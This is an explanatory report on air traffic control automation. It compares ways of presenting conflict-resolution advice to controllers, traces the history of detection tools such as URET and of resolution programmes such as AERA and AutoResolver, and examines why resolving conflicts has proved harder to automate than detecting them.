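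The algorithm was fast and usually found a route, but no controllers took part in the tests, so the results don't show that it finds better routes than controllers do with the display. The tests also assumed constant speeds and ignored the time aircraft take to turn. Zou and colleagues expect controllers to understand the algorithm more easily because it searches the same regions that the display shows, but they did not test this on users. ARTIMATION's heat map gives some reason to doubt it, because the map also showed the paths an algorithm had explored, and controllers found it harder to read than the proposal alone. The algorithm also ends with one route, so an aid that showed only that route would again be giving a single unexplained recommendation.

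### Letting the controller propose

With a what-if check, the controller proposes a change and the system tests it before the instruction goes to the aircraft. For example, a controller might try turning aircraft A 5 degrees left and learn that it will pass aircraft B at 4.7 miles, then try 10 degrees and get 7.2 miles. The controller still has to think of the solution, but no longer has to extrapolate the paths.

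US controllers already had such a tool, called URET, when Hah and colleagues tested their resolution menus in 2013. Westin reports that controllers found URET slow and had often noticed a conflict before its warning arrived. They tended to use it instead to amend routes and to replace the paper strips on which they recorded flights.

A what-else check tests many options at once. In NASA's 2012 simulation, controllers could open a menu of altitudes for any aircraft and see which were free of conflicts and how soon a conflict would occur at the others. Homola and colleagues counted 519 uses of this menu, 284 of them for aircraft that were not in conflict. The menu let controllers check an altitude before sending an aircraft there, whereas NASA's auto-resolver, which proposed complete solutions, worked only after the software had predicted a conflict. Judging an aid like this menu by its share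 of resolved conflicts may underestimate its usefulness, because it can also prevent conflicts.

The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Enhanced conflict detection and resolution support tools ease complex traffic management tasks* reports better awareness of traffic, more predictable flights and larger separation margins in European trials that included what-if and what-else checks. In one trial, the tools ran in shadow mode, alongside real traffic but without controlling it. The trials also included new planning procedures and other tools, so the checks may account for only part of the improvement.

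Proposing their own solutions can improve operators' judgement, as it did for the pilots who sketched their own routes in the flight-planning experiment, but it can also lead to inefficient choices. One pilot, for example, planned a long detour around the storm. A what-if check would confirm that the detour was safe but would not reveal a shorter route.

### Critics and evidence

A critiquing system lets the operator work unaided and responds only when it finds a problem with the operator's plan. It takes no time when the plan is good, and it cannot influence the operator's first idea. But skilled operators usually make good plans, so even an accurate critic can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 20 plans in 1,000 are bad, and the critic objects to 90 per cent of the bad plans and 5 per cent of the good ones. It will object to 18 bad plans and 49 good ones. An operator who learns that almost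 three objections in four are wrong may start to dismiss them.

The experiment in *Evaluation of a Decision Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support* used a critic to decide when to offer advice. Each time the participant turned an aircraft, the system counted the pairs of aircraft now heading for a conflict. It compared this count with the results of four alternatives, which were to turn either aircraft left or right, and recorded a mistake if the best alternative would have led to fewer conflicts. After one, two or three mistakes, depending on the condition, it highlighted the aircraft in the new conflicts and recommended turns for 30 seconds.

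The participants were students and university staff. When one mistake was enough to trigger advice, they created about eight additional conflicts per run, and more when advice came later or not at all. The automation created about three when it ran the same traffic alone. Participants accepted about 85 per cent of the advice, and the only loss of separation came after someone rejected a recommendation. The advice did not significantly reduce workload. Participants gave fewer heading instructions, but they also had to answer the recommendations.

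Much of the participants' frustration came from how the critic defined a mistake. They sometimes put an aircraft on a conflicting course deliberately, planning to turn it again later, but the critic treated every turn as final. Professional controllers probably make longer plans, which would make this problem worse. The researchers suggest that an aid may do better by showing information, as a solution-space display does, and leaving the decision to the controller.

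The computer scientist Tim Miller has proposed that the aid give evidence for and against the hypotheses the user is considering, instead of recommending an answer. He calls this evaluative AI. Suppose a third aircraft, C, is near A's path, as in the earlier example, and the controller considers turning A 10 degrees left. The aid would show that A passes B at a comfortable 7.2 miles but passes C at only 3 miles. For a 15-degree turn, it would show that A avoids both aircraft but flies about 3.4 extra miles.

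This approach addresses two weaknesses of an explained recommendation, because the controller starts from their own idea and the aid does not argue only for the option it prefers. The aid could still mislead by leaving out an important fact, and a controller who never considers moving B may never see the evidence for doing so. Reading the evidence also takes time, so the approach is more promising for planning 15 minutes ahead than for a conflict 2 minutes away.

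### Advice on request and adjustable margins

The simplest way to avoid interrupting controllers is to wait for them to ask. NASA's controllers requested a solution from the auto-resolver in 22 per cent of conflicts, most often 8 or 9 minutes before the predicted loss of separation. The rate was 34 per cent in the sector with the fewest conflicts and 6 per cent in one of the two sectors with the most. Busy controllers may have had no time to ask, but each sector had one controller, so personal preference could also explain the difference.

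As a compromise, Hah and colleagues' aid proposed a solution as soon as the controller began to enter an instruction. The controller did not have to request the advice separately, and it came when they were already dealing with the aircraft. By then, however, the controller probably had a solution in mind, so the advice was more likely to be a second opinion than a first idea.

Controllers can also disagree with an aid only about how much space to leave, as some did in MAHALO. An adjustable safety margin could settle such disagreements without any attempt to learn a controller's style. For a margin of m miles, the headings that A must avoid at its present speed cover an angle of:

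4 × arcsin(m/58.7)

Keeping the legal minimum of 5 miles rules out about 20 degrees of headings, while keeping 7 miles rules out 27 degrees and 10 miles rules out 39. In light traffic, the controller may gladly give up the extra headings. In a crowded sector, a wide margin may leave no safe heading, so the display should still show where the legal minimum lies.

Zou and colleagues' algorithm has a similar setting, which shifts the balance between short delays and wide separation. With two aircraft, giving more weight to separation kept them further apart but lengthened delays. With 20 aircraft, much of the benefit disappeared because the algorithm could not find a conflict-free route for every one.

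### When is one answer better?

No trial has compared all these designs on the same traffic, so the table combines the available results with inferences from how each design works.

| What the aid provides | Time and workload | Decision quality | Catching errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | Quick if easy to check, but a refusal means starting again | Depends heavily on the aid's objective | Weak if the controller accepts without checking |
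| Ranked list | Quick only if the controller stops early | The controller can correct a poor ranking | All the options may share a fault |
| Solution-space display | Quick to read after training, but can be cluttered | Safe choices may be inefficient | Reveals unsafe turns by the controller or the aid |
| What-if check | Grows with the number of attempts | Limited by the controller's ideas | Catches unsafe plans before the pilot receives them |
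| Critic | Almost none until it objects | Leaves good plans alone | Catches the controller's mistakes, with false alarms |
| Evidence for and against | Probably the most reading | May help with difficult choices | Depends on which evidence the aid includes |

A single answer is better when there is no time to compare several, or when two people must coordinate their actions, as with emergency commands to pilots. It can also be better when the options are almost equal. If turning aircraft A left is about as good as turning aircraft B left, a controller wastes time by studying both.

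Plans that involve many aircraft are a harder case. A solution-space display for aircraft A assumes that the other aircraft will keep to their current plans. If the best solution turns A, B and C together, the controller may not find it by examining one aircraft at a time, and changing one of the three turns may mean the other two no longer work. Showing a single plan for all three makes sense if the aid reliably plans better than the controller, though the controller will find that plan harder to check.

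For an ordinary conflict between two aircraft, a designer can combine the formats by drawing one recommended turn on a solution-space display. The controller can immediately see whether the turn is clear of traffic and can choose another from the same display if it is unsuitable. MUFASA's simulator worked this way. Controllers still refused some of the advice, but the screen already showed the safe headings, so they did not have to solve the conflict from scratch.

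## How far has automation got in detecting conflicts, and how far in resolving them?

Controllers have seen recommended turns like MUFASA's mostly in simulators, whereas software that only detects conflicts has been part of their daily work since 1980. A fair comparison has to cover both what each system does (detect conflicts, propose resolutions or carry them out) and where it does so (in a laboratory, on trial or in a working control room). In practical terms, a program that separates aircraft by itself in a simulation has got less far than a simple alarm that controllers use every day.

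### Warnings two minutes ahead

The simplest detection tool, the short-term conflict alert, projects each aircraft's path a short way ahead and warns the controller if two are about to come too close. In his doctoral thesis at Dresden, *Full Automation of Air Traffic Management in High Complexity Airspace*, Ehrmanntraut (2010) traces the alert to the Maastricht control centre in 1980. Many centres around the world have since adopted it, and he credits it with a large contribution to safety.

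The alert is meant to catch conflicts that the controller has missed. *Analysis for Enabling Benefits at User Request Evaluation Tool (URET) Field Sites* (Walker, 2004), a report for the US research organisation MITRE, cites a study of controllers' errors in Atlanta's airspace. In 73 per cent of cases, the controllers did not know a problem was developing.

Even so, not all controllers welcomed automatic detection. Nelson (2024), who joined MITRE as an engineer in 1984, recalls in *AERA 3 and the NAS Plan* a mixed reaction to an early American function that found conflicts controllers had not corrected. The function was known as the "snitch patch".

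A short-term alert also leaves little time to act. Aircraft A and B, on their crossing courses, will lose separation in 4.8 minutes, and A can prevent this by turning left 5.6 degrees. If the controller learned of the conflict only 2 minutes ahead, A would have to turn about 12 degrees, even if the pilot responded at once. With 7 minutes' notice, a turn of about 4 degrees would be enough.

### Probes that look 20 minutes ahead

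A medium-term probe gives controllers time to plan. The American probe, URET, uses flight plans, radar tracks, wind and temperature forecasts, and performance data for each aircraft type to predict every flight's path up to 20 minutes ahead. It keeps adjusting the prediction to match the aircraft's observed speed and rate of climb. If two predicted paths come too close, URET warns the sector where the conflict will begin, with an average of about 12 minutes' notice.

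MITRE and the FAA installed a prototype conflict probe at the Indianapolis and Memphis centres in 1996 and 1997. Six centres began using a production version between December 2001 and April 2002, and four more had begun by February 2004. The FAA planned to equip the remaining centres in the continental United States by 2006. In Britain, NATS uses a probe called iFACTS.

Maastricht has had a more modest tool, VERA, since 1993. The controller decides which pairs of aircraft to check, and VERA shows where the two aircraft in each pair will be when they are closest.

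Walker reports an analysis of 37 controllers' errors at Indianapolis and Memphis while the URET prototype was running there. Where the data were reliable, URET gave an average of seven minutes' warning, compared with about two for the short-term alert, which is good evidence that it could detect conflicts earlier. But the errors still happened. Some sectors may not yet have been using URET, since the two centres did not fully adopt it until July 1999, and controllers who had it may not have looked at its warnings.

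### What controllers did with URET

By mid-2004, eight of the ten equipped centres were using URET at every sector. This is weak evidence that controllers relied on its conflict warnings, because FAA rules also made URET's list of aircraft the main source of flight data, replacing most paper strips. MITRE staff who visited the centres found that controllers valued the list and how easily they could enter route changes, but that many did not check the conflict warnings systematically.

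The controllers had several reasons. Some thought 20 minutes was too far ahead. The list marked an aircraft as in conflict without showing which other aircraft was involved. It also gave alerts for aircraft due to make a routine level change that the controller had not yet cleared. Some controllers took pride in knowing their sector and did not think they needed the help.

Staffing further reduced the use of URET's warnings. MITRE had designed the tool mainly for sectors with two controllers, but it saved so much time on paperwork that centres more often left a sector to one person, which MITRE had not expected. A controller working alone had to concentrate on the radar display and had less attention for URET, which had a separate screen, keyboard and trackball.

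Bolic and Hansen (2005), in *Automation adoption and adaptation*, also found that controllers often used URET in ways its designers had not intended, and that its use varied between centres and between teams. Better training may have helped the later centres adopt URET faster. Their courses spent more time on finding and resolving conflicts, and they adopted it in about five months, whereas some earlier centres took more than a year. But Walker still found that controllers at the later centres used the conflict warnings inconsistently.

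URET's measured benefits came mainly from shorter routes. With the tool, controllers more often let aircraft skip a bend in their planned route and fly direct to a later point. The FAA estimated that ten centres made about 13,400 more route changes a day in June 2004 than before URET, an increase of 48 per cent. At 4.5 miles saved per change, this comes to about 60,000 miles a day. The estimate compares one summer month with the average for a whole year, so seasonal weather may account for part of the increase. AIN's *URET comes online en route centers* (2006) put the total savings since 1999 at $626.5 million, or 89.5 million miles at Walker's figure of $7 a mile.

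Other probes have had similar trouble. Guleria, Tran and colleagues write in *A Machine Learning Framework for Predicting ATC Conflict Resolution Strategies* that controllers rarely use medium-term conflict detection because it gives too many false alarms and misses some conflicts. That claim is too broad to apply to every centre, but it fits what MITRE staff saw. Centres have installed more automated conflict detection than controllers rely on.

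### Programmes that aimed higher

Since the 1980s, airliners have carried TCAS, a form of automatic conflict resolution that acts only in the last half-minute or so before a possible collision. Several large programmes tried to automate resolution in the minutes before that, when controllers do their work, but did not get it into control rooms.

The American programme, AERA (Automated En Route Air Traffic Control), was part of a national modernisation plan that the FAA published in 1981. Each of AERA's three phases was to move more decisions from people to computers. In the last phase, AERA 3, software would keep aircraft apart under human supervision. The 1985 version of the plan scheduled the first phase to be running in 1993 and the other two by 2000. Nelson estimates that about 150 people at MITRE were working on AERA around 1990.

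In 1994 Congress cancelled the new computer system that AERA needed, apparently because its cost kept rising. (Ehrmanntraut dates the end of AERA 3 to 1989, but Nelson worked on it from 1990 to 1993.) Very little of AERA reached controllers. When Nelson left the FAA in 2011, the only part he knew was in use was a version of the flight plan probe, which detects conflicts.

ARC 2000, a Eurocontrol project of the early 1990s, also aimed at full automation. It produced a demonstration program that resolved conflicts in accelerated simulations, but Eurocontrol abandoned the project in 1995. *Optimal resolution of en route conflicts* (Granger, Durand and Alliot, 1997) points out that ARC 2000 needed every aircraft to have equipment for following a path in space and time, and that it did not allow for uncertainty in speed.

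PHARE, a European research programme that ran from 1989 to 1999, also used paths with a time attached to every point. The journalist Julian Moxon reported that PHARE fitted experimental flight management systems to two aircraft, a Cessna Citation and a BAC One-Eleven, and linked them to air traffic control simulators. Eurocontrol said the aircraft could predict and fly such paths accurately. PHARE's software detected conflicts, but controllers resolved them using the Highly Interactive Problem Solver, the display that marks unsafe places on the map.

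Programs could still find resolutions. In 1997, a solver developed by Granger and colleagues resolved every conflict in a simulation of a busy day of traffic over France, based on real flight plans. It allowed for errors in speed and in rates of climb and descent, and was designed to limit both delays and the number of instructions. But the simulated aircraft always followed its instructions.

### One programme, two outcomes

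The clearest comparison between detection and resolution comes from two tools that grew out of AERA. According to Ehrmanntraut, the programme's second phase produced URET, which detected conflicts. Kirk, Bowen and colleagues at MITRE trace PARR, a companion tool that proposed resolutions, to the same programme. They first developed PARR for laboratory trials with controllers in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and later built it as a series of additions to URET. The two tools shared an organisation, a sponsor and a way of predicting flight paths, but URET went to control centres across the country, while PARR was still a prototype when Ehrmanntraut described it in 2010.

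*PARR resolving problems strategically* (Aviation Today, 2003), an article by two of the engineers who led the work on PARR (Problem Analysis, Resolution and Ranking), describes how the tool would operate. A controller who saw a URET warning could ask PARR for solutions. It would then try climbs, descents, turns, route changes and speed changes, look for paths free of conflict for the next 20 minutes, and rank the results by what it estimated airlines and controllers would prefer.

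Each resolution moved only one aircraft and returned it to its original route. For A and B, PARR could have offered a left turn for either aircraft, but not the more efficient solution of turning both by 2.8 degrees. It also factored in each aircraft's equipment and phase of flight, so it would favour a descent for an aircraft that was about to descend.

In a simpler part of the project, the software would check every entry when a controller opened a menu of altitudes, speeds or points further along the route, and colour those that led to a conflict. MITRE and the FAA had finished the research on these menus by 2003 and planned to add them to URET soon, while the ranked resolutions were still under evaluation. Ten years later, the FAA was testing ranked resolutions on twelve controllers in a laboratory.

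An early version of VERA, used at Maastricht, also advised the controller on how to resolve the conflict between two aircraft the controller had picked. Ehrmanntraut reports that the centre switched this function off because the predictions were too inaccurate, which made the advice keep changing. VERA's detection function stayed in use. CORA, Eurocontrol's other attempt at a list of resolutions, ended in 2004 at the stage of simulator prototypes.

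### NASA's automated airspace

NASA continued to pursue full automation after AERA ended. In the Advanced Airspace Concept, proposed by NASA engineer Heinz Erzberger, a ground computer detects conflicts, works out resolutions and sends them by data link to suitably equipped aircraft. Controllers handle the other aircraft and manage the overall flow. In the concept's most ambitious form, the computer would separate all aircraft without a controller's direct involvement.

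The program that works out the resolutions is called AutoResolver. An interactive version of it produced the proposals that NASA's controllers often refused in 2012. The controllers were working in the third of the simulation's four stages, between manual control and nearly full automation, when only half the aircraft had data link. Homola and colleagues note that this mixed traffic proved difficult for both safety and acceptability. Any real system would probably have to pass through such a stage, because airlines would not equip all their aircraft on the same day.

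NASA had also tested automated separation under harder conditions, with bad weather and aircraft that needed to arrive at set times. *Automated Air Traffic Control Operations with Weather and Time-Constraints* (Prevot, 2011) reports this simulation, which was run in early 2010 with fifteen controllers and supervisors, some of them recently retired.

By 2022, AutoResolver had still not controlled live traffic. Windhorst, Lauderdale and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of an Automated System for Arrival Traffic Management*, say that this was not feasible for safety reasons, so they used recorded traffic from one clear day in September 2019. When a flight bound for Newark came within 250 miles of the airport, AutoResolver took over a simulated copy of it, while all the other traffic flew as it had in the recording. The simulated flights burned an average of 346 pounds (157 kilograms) less fuel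 than the real ones.

The comparison favours AutoResolver, which had two advantages that the controllers on the day lacked. The simulation gave it the recorded tracks of every other aircraft, so it had their exact future paths. It also predicted the paths of its own aircraft with the same program that moved them, so those predictions stayed accurate. Windhorst and colleagues chose these conditions to see how well AutoResolver could perform at its best.

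Parts of AutoResolver have been tested in flight. The system produced flight plan changes that would bring an aircraft to a given point at a given time, and it predicted the arrival time to within 30 seconds, at least as accurately as the aircraft's own computer. However, an aircraft flying at the speed of A and B covers 4 miles in 30 seconds, which is most of the legal minimum separation, though arriving aircraft fly more slowly.

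Other researchers have tried to move the whole task into the cockpit. Eurocontrol's FREER project began work in 1995 on aircraft that would detect and resolve conflicts themselves, and NASA ran a similar programme. By 2010 this research had produced many prototypes and some live trials.

### The position in late 2026

Alerts and probes are established, and several groups are working on the next step. The table shows what each current system does and how far it has got.

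| System | What it does | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term alerts and medium-term probes | Detect conflicts | In use |
| LORD, at Maastricht | Shows safe and unsafe actions | In use since 2024 |
| ARGOS, at Maastricht | Would propose resolutions and sometimes carry them out | Planned |
| JARVIS digital assistant, France | Proposes resolutions | On trial in a simulator |
| DIRC, Germany | Carries out some of a controller's tasks | Tested in simulations |
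| Project Bluebird's agents, Britain | Control simulated traffic | Research |
| SMART, United States | Proposes changes to routes and schedules | Pilot project planned |

Maastricht has the most explicit plan for moving from detection to resolution. EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet* presents ARGOS as the centre's next-generation control system. It would show controllers all conflict-free solutions, propose the best ones, and carry some out itself under certain conditions, such as in night traffic. This would take the centre from level 2 to beyond level 4 on Sheridan's ten-level scale. The factsheet describes the centre's present aids as limited to detection, but LORD already partly shows controllers their conflict-free options by marking which actions are safe. ARGOS would start acting on its own in quiet traffic, when mistakes are easier to correct but controllers also need the least help.

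The SESAR project JARVIS is testing advice on resolving conflicts on a smaller scale. Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants* reports the organisers' account of a three-day trial at the French civil aviation university, ENAC. Eight en-route controllers, each with more than ten years' experience, handled traffic under three conditions. In one, they had only a conflict-detection tool. In another, they also received resolutions from an AI system trained on real controllers' decisions. In the third, the resolutions followed rules based on expert judgement.

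This design can separate the effect of receiving advice from the effect of how the software produced it, which most earlier trials could not do. But with eight controllers, it is likely to detect only large differences. The organisers said it was too early to give results.

The Digital Interactive Reliable Controller (DIRC), built by Germany's aerospace centre, DLR, performs selected tasks by itself and agrees with the human controller on who does what. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DLR studies human-AI collaboration for future flight operations* reports that teams of one person and DIRC managed up to 25 per cent more traffic in simulations than the current maximum for a sector. That result is for the whole team, and DIRC could have produced it by taking over routine work, such as handing aircraft to the next sector, without resolving any difficult conflicts.

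In Britain, Project Bluebird's agents remain in the laboratory. In June 2026 NATS hosted a Eurocontrol working group through which Europe's air traffic services share their work on automation. The visitors saw the tools in use at the Swanwick control centre, and Bluebird at the research laboratory the next day. Much of the discussion was about how to test prototypes before they go into service.

*Back To The Future*, an article by Domogala for the international federation of controllers' associations, compares AERA 3 with current European proposals, in which software would first suggest solutions and later resolve conflicts by itself. AERA had the same sequence of phases forty years ago. The comparison is a good reason to be cautious about the new projects' timetables, but it doesn't show that they will fail, since they have data link and far more computing power.

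The most expensive of the new American tools is SMART, an $875 million system that Air Space Intelligence is building for the FAA. The US government unveiled it in September 2026. The company's chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, says in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* that SMART does not automate air traffic control. News reports have called it AI for air traffic control, and a congressman whose district includes one of Washington's airports objected to an "unproven AI air traffic control system".

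SMART advises traffic managers, who decide how to route and schedule flights across the whole airspace during bad weather or congestion. It draws on more than 200 data sources and recommends changes, which a manager can accept or refuse. The first pilot project will cover three airports in the Washington area. If it works, SMART might delay aircraft A on the ground or send it by another route, so that it never crosses B's path. If their courses do cross, a controller still has to decide which aircraft should turn.

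## Why is resolving a conflict harder to automate than detecting one?

Software has warned controllers about conflicts since 1980, but in 2026 it still seldom proposes how to resolve them. Automated resolution may lag because conflicts have no single right answer, it needs better predictions, its mistakes are too serious for it to be approved, it is too hard to test, or controllers don't want it.

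TCAS has resolved conflicts by giving pilots commands for decades, so software can do the job. But TCAS looks only about half a minute ahead, chooses mainly between climbing and descending, and issues commands that pilots are generally required by law to follow. Because these conditions remove most of the possible obstacles to automation at once, it is hard to tell from TCAS's success which obstacle matters most.

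### Many acceptable answers

A conflict detection program predicts whether two aircraft will pass within 5 miles of each other. If nobody intervenes, engineers can check its predictions against what happened, count its false and missed alerts, and compare it with another program on the same traffic. Controllers usually do intervene, so engineers have to estimate what would have happened, but they can do this without deciding what a good outcome would be.

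A resolution can also be plainly wrong. Slowing B by 10 per cent resolves the conflict, with a closest distance of 5.2 miles. Slowing A by 10 per cent cuts the distance to about 1 mile, because A loses its small lead to the crossing point. Arithmetic is enough to reject slowing A, but not to choose between slowing B, turning A left by 10 degrees and turning B left by 10 degrees. That choice depends on how much the designer cares about fuel, delay, safety margins and the controller's workload.

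*Insights into Conflict Detection and Resolution Integration in AI-Enhanced Air Traffic Control* (Pérez-Castán, Albalá Pedrera and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that ranks safe solutions to a conflict by a fixed series of criteria. The tool is part of AWARE, a European project to build an AI assistant for en-route controllers. Solutions that cause no later problem and need no follow-up instruction come first, followed by those that save the aircraft distance or fuel. The remaining criteria favour small changes of level, moving the aircraft that is further from the conflict, and small changes of route.

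The researchers showed the tool to controllers at the Malmö control centre in November 2025 and interviewed nine, from several countries' air traffic services. They generally preferred turns, shortcuts and speed changes, and found level changes more intrusive. The controllers in the Atlanta radar records mostly did the opposite. Some of the nine worked near airports, where interrupting a climb wastes fuel, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a ranking that suits one control centre may irritate controllers in another.

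Some preferences are also hard to express as numbers. Kent and colleagues point out that controllers expect tidy headings, standard traffic flows and manoeuvres that look natural. An optimiser can meet every formal requirement and still produce paths that look erratic to controllers.

The lack of an agreed objective is a better explanation for why controllers refuse safe advice than for why so few aids exist. Controllers disagree with one another and still manage the traffic, so an aid could be useful without always finding the solution a particular controller prefers. But the objective does seem to matter when an aid recommends a single action. Maastricht's LORD display, which marks safe actions and leaves the choice to the controller, entered service before the centre had an aid that proposes the best action.

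### New conflicts and late turns

A program that resolves conflicts also has to detect them, many times over. AWARE looks for conflicts up to 15 minutes ahead and starts proposing solutions 10 minutes before the closest point of approach. For each of the two aircraft, it considers several possible manoeuvres:

- climbing early to the planned cruising level
- flying directly to a later point on the route
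- staying level until the other aircraft has passed
- stopping a climb or descent at a safe level
- climbing or descending by 1,000 or 2,000 feet

It then sends each new path back through the detection program, which checks it against the rest of the traffic.

The researchers tested the tool on traffic from Swiss airspace on 4 July 2025, changing some entry times to create conflicts. In one example, an aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet while another descended towards the same level, and the two would meet in two minutes. The tool tested nine manoeuvres and rejected seven, six because they would have caused a conflict with the same third aircraft and one because it would not have resolved the original conflict. The two that worked were shortcuts for the cruising aircraft, and both required the controller to coordinate with the next sector. A detection program would only have had to report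 the conflict between the first two aircraft.

Advice must also remain safe while people act on it. The controller has to read it, decide and tell the pilot, who then has to respond. AWARE therefore tests each manoeuvre three times, as if the aircraft started it immediately, after 15 seconds and after 30 seconds. It counts the manoeuvre as free of conflict only if it passes all three tests. The advice expires after 30 seconds, and the tool recalculates if the conflict remains.

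AWARE does not yet propose headings or speed changes, but the same test is easy to apply to A and B. The table gives the closest distance between them for each starting time, assuming the change is instant.

| Change | Immediately | After 15 seconds | After 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A turns 5.6 degrees left | 5.0 miles | 4.9 miles | 4.7 miles |
| B slows by 10 per cent | 5.2 miles | 5.1 miles | 4.9 miles |
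| A turns 10 degrees left | 7.2 miles | 7.0 miles | 6.7 miles |

Only the 10-degree turn passes. Slowing B is legal if it happens within 15 seconds but not if it takes 30, and the real result would be worse because an airliner can't lose 48 knots instantly. By contrast, a warning that reaches the controller 30 seconds late is still true and leaves 4.3 minutes to act instead of 4.8.

The calculations are not the obstacle, at least for one conflict at a time. On an ordinary desktop computer, AWARE took less than a second to check all 45 pairs among ten aircraft, and one or two seconds to work through the possible solutions to a conflict.

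Resolving several conflicts at once is harder than resolving one. AWARE treats each pair of aircraft separately, so it does not look for a single solution to two conflicts involving the same aircraft. Mallard, the Project Bluebird agent that works through a ranked list of strategies, searches for a plan for the whole sector. After each change it simulates all the traffic again, deals with any new conflict, and goes back and tries something else if it gets stuck. It also tests its plans against different winds, slow pilot responses and 15 minutes without radio contact. To keep the search manageable, its designers assume that aircraft follow fixed lanes 7 miles apart, an arrangement meant for future airspace. They have tested Mallard only in simplified scenarios.

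A resolution must also follow local procedures, many of which are missing from the software. The controllers who saw AWARE said that neighbouring sectors may require anything from 3 to 20 miles of separation, so traffic that is legal in one sector may be too close in the next. They also rely on unwritten arrangements with their neighbours. AWARE favours shortcuts, but a shortcut may send an aircraft to a control centre that was not on its flight plan. Controllers also said they would feel obliged to watch a 7-mile crossing more closely if it was legal but contrary to local practice.

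A detection program must include the required separation but few of these other rules. Programmers could add many of them to a resolution aid, but only centre by centre. The aid must also avoid contradicting TCAS. In the last minute before the closest point of approach, AWARE stops proposing climbs or descents of 1,000 or 2,000 feet, because TCAS may soon order a vertical manoeuvre.

### How prediction errors affect advice

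If the forecast misses a headwind that slows A by 24 knots, the warning about A and B is still correct, because they would pass 0.6 miles apart instead of 2.1. But the advice to slow B by 10 per cent would now be wrong, because it would give only 3.7 miles of separation, not the 5.2 that the aid predicted. A 10-degree left turn by A would still work, with about 5.4 miles.

The advice to slow B fails because it aims so close to the limit. A program that looks for the smallest possible change will usually leave the aircraft barely 5 miles apart, where even a small error matters. Suppose that errors in the predicted closest distance follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 miles. If the program predicts 2.1 miles for A and B, there is only about a 3 per cent chance that they would actually pass more than 5 miles apart. If it then proposes a turn that should leave exactly 5 miles,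 there is a 50 per cent chance that they will pass too close. To reduce that chance to 5 per cent, the turn would have to aim for:

5 + 1.645 × 1.5 = about 7.5 miles

This requires a left turn of about 10.5 degrees instead of 5.6. The nine controllers similarly considered an extra 2 to 5 miles appropriate en route. But a larger margin rules out more headings, so in crowded airspace a program may have to offer either a risky solution or none.

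Prediction errors also harm detection by causing false and missed alerts when aircraft pass close to the 5-mile limit. Pérez-Castán and colleagues note that a program with poorer predictions can't look as far ahead if these errors are to stay acceptable. The controllers told them that wind and speed restrictions often make predicted paths wrong, and that they correct for this themselves by watching each aircraft's actual speed on radar.

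A detection program can revise its warning at the next radar update, usually with little disruption. A resolution is harder to change once the pilot has begun a turn, because correcting it takes a second instruction and the first may already have used up some of the available space. Maastricht dropped VERA's constantly changing advice but kept its detection function.

This is good evidence for the technical explanation, because the same tool in the same control room succeeded at detecting conflicts and failed at resolving them. The history of detection also supports it. Alerts that look two minutes ahead became standard, while American controllers used the warnings from a 20-minute probe inconsistently. The limits of prediction seem to affect both tasks, but they affect resolution sooner.

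### Who answers for a wrong turn?

A false warning about aircraft A and B takes up some of the controller's attention. If the controller accepts wrong advice to slow A by 10 per cent, the two aircraft will pass only a mile apart. A missed warning can also end badly, but a wrong instruction can put aircraft in danger that were safe before.

The nine controllers overwhelmingly preferred an aid that assists them to one that acts alone, mainly because they would remain legally and ethically responsible for the aircraft. AWARE's designers plan both kinds. In the mode that acts alone, the tool notifies the controller of its solution, initially 30 seconds in advance, and then carries it out, but the controller remains formally responsible. Pérez-Castán and colleagues accept that designers and regulators still need to settle who would be liable for a mistake.

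Another problem arises if software handles simple flights and controllers handle the rest, as Maastricht has considered. When a controller's flight A conflicts with the software's flight B, someone has to decide whether the controller or the software resolves the conflict. de Rooij, Tisza and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-Automation Teamwork in Shared En-Route Air Traffic Control*, set out three options. The controller can resolve it, the software can propose a solution, or the software can steer B around A. The last option saves the controller work but rules out moving A, even when that would be better.

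Responsibility is a strong reason to leave the final decision with controllers, but a weaker reason to withhold advice from them. In 1998 a National Research Council panel opposed letting automation do more than suggest a single option when a decision is risky, but it also called aids for resolving conflicts especially important for the near future.

### Europe's levels for AI systems

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI systems by how much authority they leave to the user. The table summarises the scheme from EASA's March 2024 concept paper, with examples for A and B.

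| Level | What the system does | The person's authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps gather and analyse information | Full | Predicts that A and B will pass 2.1 miles apart |
| 1B | Helps the person decide | Full | Suggests that B turn 10 degrees left |
| 2A | Acts under the person's direction | Full | Sends the turn to B once the controller approves |
| 2B | Decides and acts under supervision | Partial | Turns B itself while the controller watches and can intervene |
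| 3A | Decides and acts, with a person as a safeguard | Limited | Separates the traffic and alerts a controller to problems |
| 3B | Decides and acts alone | None, as nobody is involved | Separates the traffic without a controller |

Detection (level 1A) and advice (level 1B) both leave the controller with full authority, so the scheme gives little reason for advice to lag far behind warnings. It gives more reason for automatic action to lag, because the controller starts to give up authority at level 2B.

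EASA also assigns air traffic software an assurance level based on how serious a failure would be, and the most critical software needs the strongest evidence. At the two most critical levels, EASA will initially refuse software that uses supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples. It is stricter still about programs that learn from unlabelled data. A system that sent turn instructions to aircraft by itself might fall under these limits, depending on its safety assessment.

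The 2024 scheme covers only machine learning. AWARE's resolution program follows rules that people wrote, so the scheme would not apply to that program on its own. EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of the concept paper for comment in June. The draft adds symbolic AI (systems built on explicit rules and knowledge), reinforcement learning and level 3.

None of this can explain the earlier failures, because EASA published its first guidance on machine learning in 2021, long after AERA, ARC 2000 and CORA had ended. Those programmes would still have had to satisfy the ordinary safety rules for air traffic software, which may have slowed them.

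### Explanation, oversight and the EU AI Act

EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information, at the right time and in the right amount of detail, about how an AI system produces its results. It separates what engineers and accident investigators need from what a controller needs during work. This distinction is sensible because a controller has far less time to read.

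But an aid could meet this definition without helping the controller much. Fok and Weld's argument about verifiable answers suggests that a controller needs to see whether the proposed turn is safe, and an explanation of how the program chose the turn may not show that. The facts that AWARE stores for each solution come closer to showing it. They include whether the solution is free of conflict, which aircraft is in the way if it isn't, how long the advice remains valid and whether another controller must agree.

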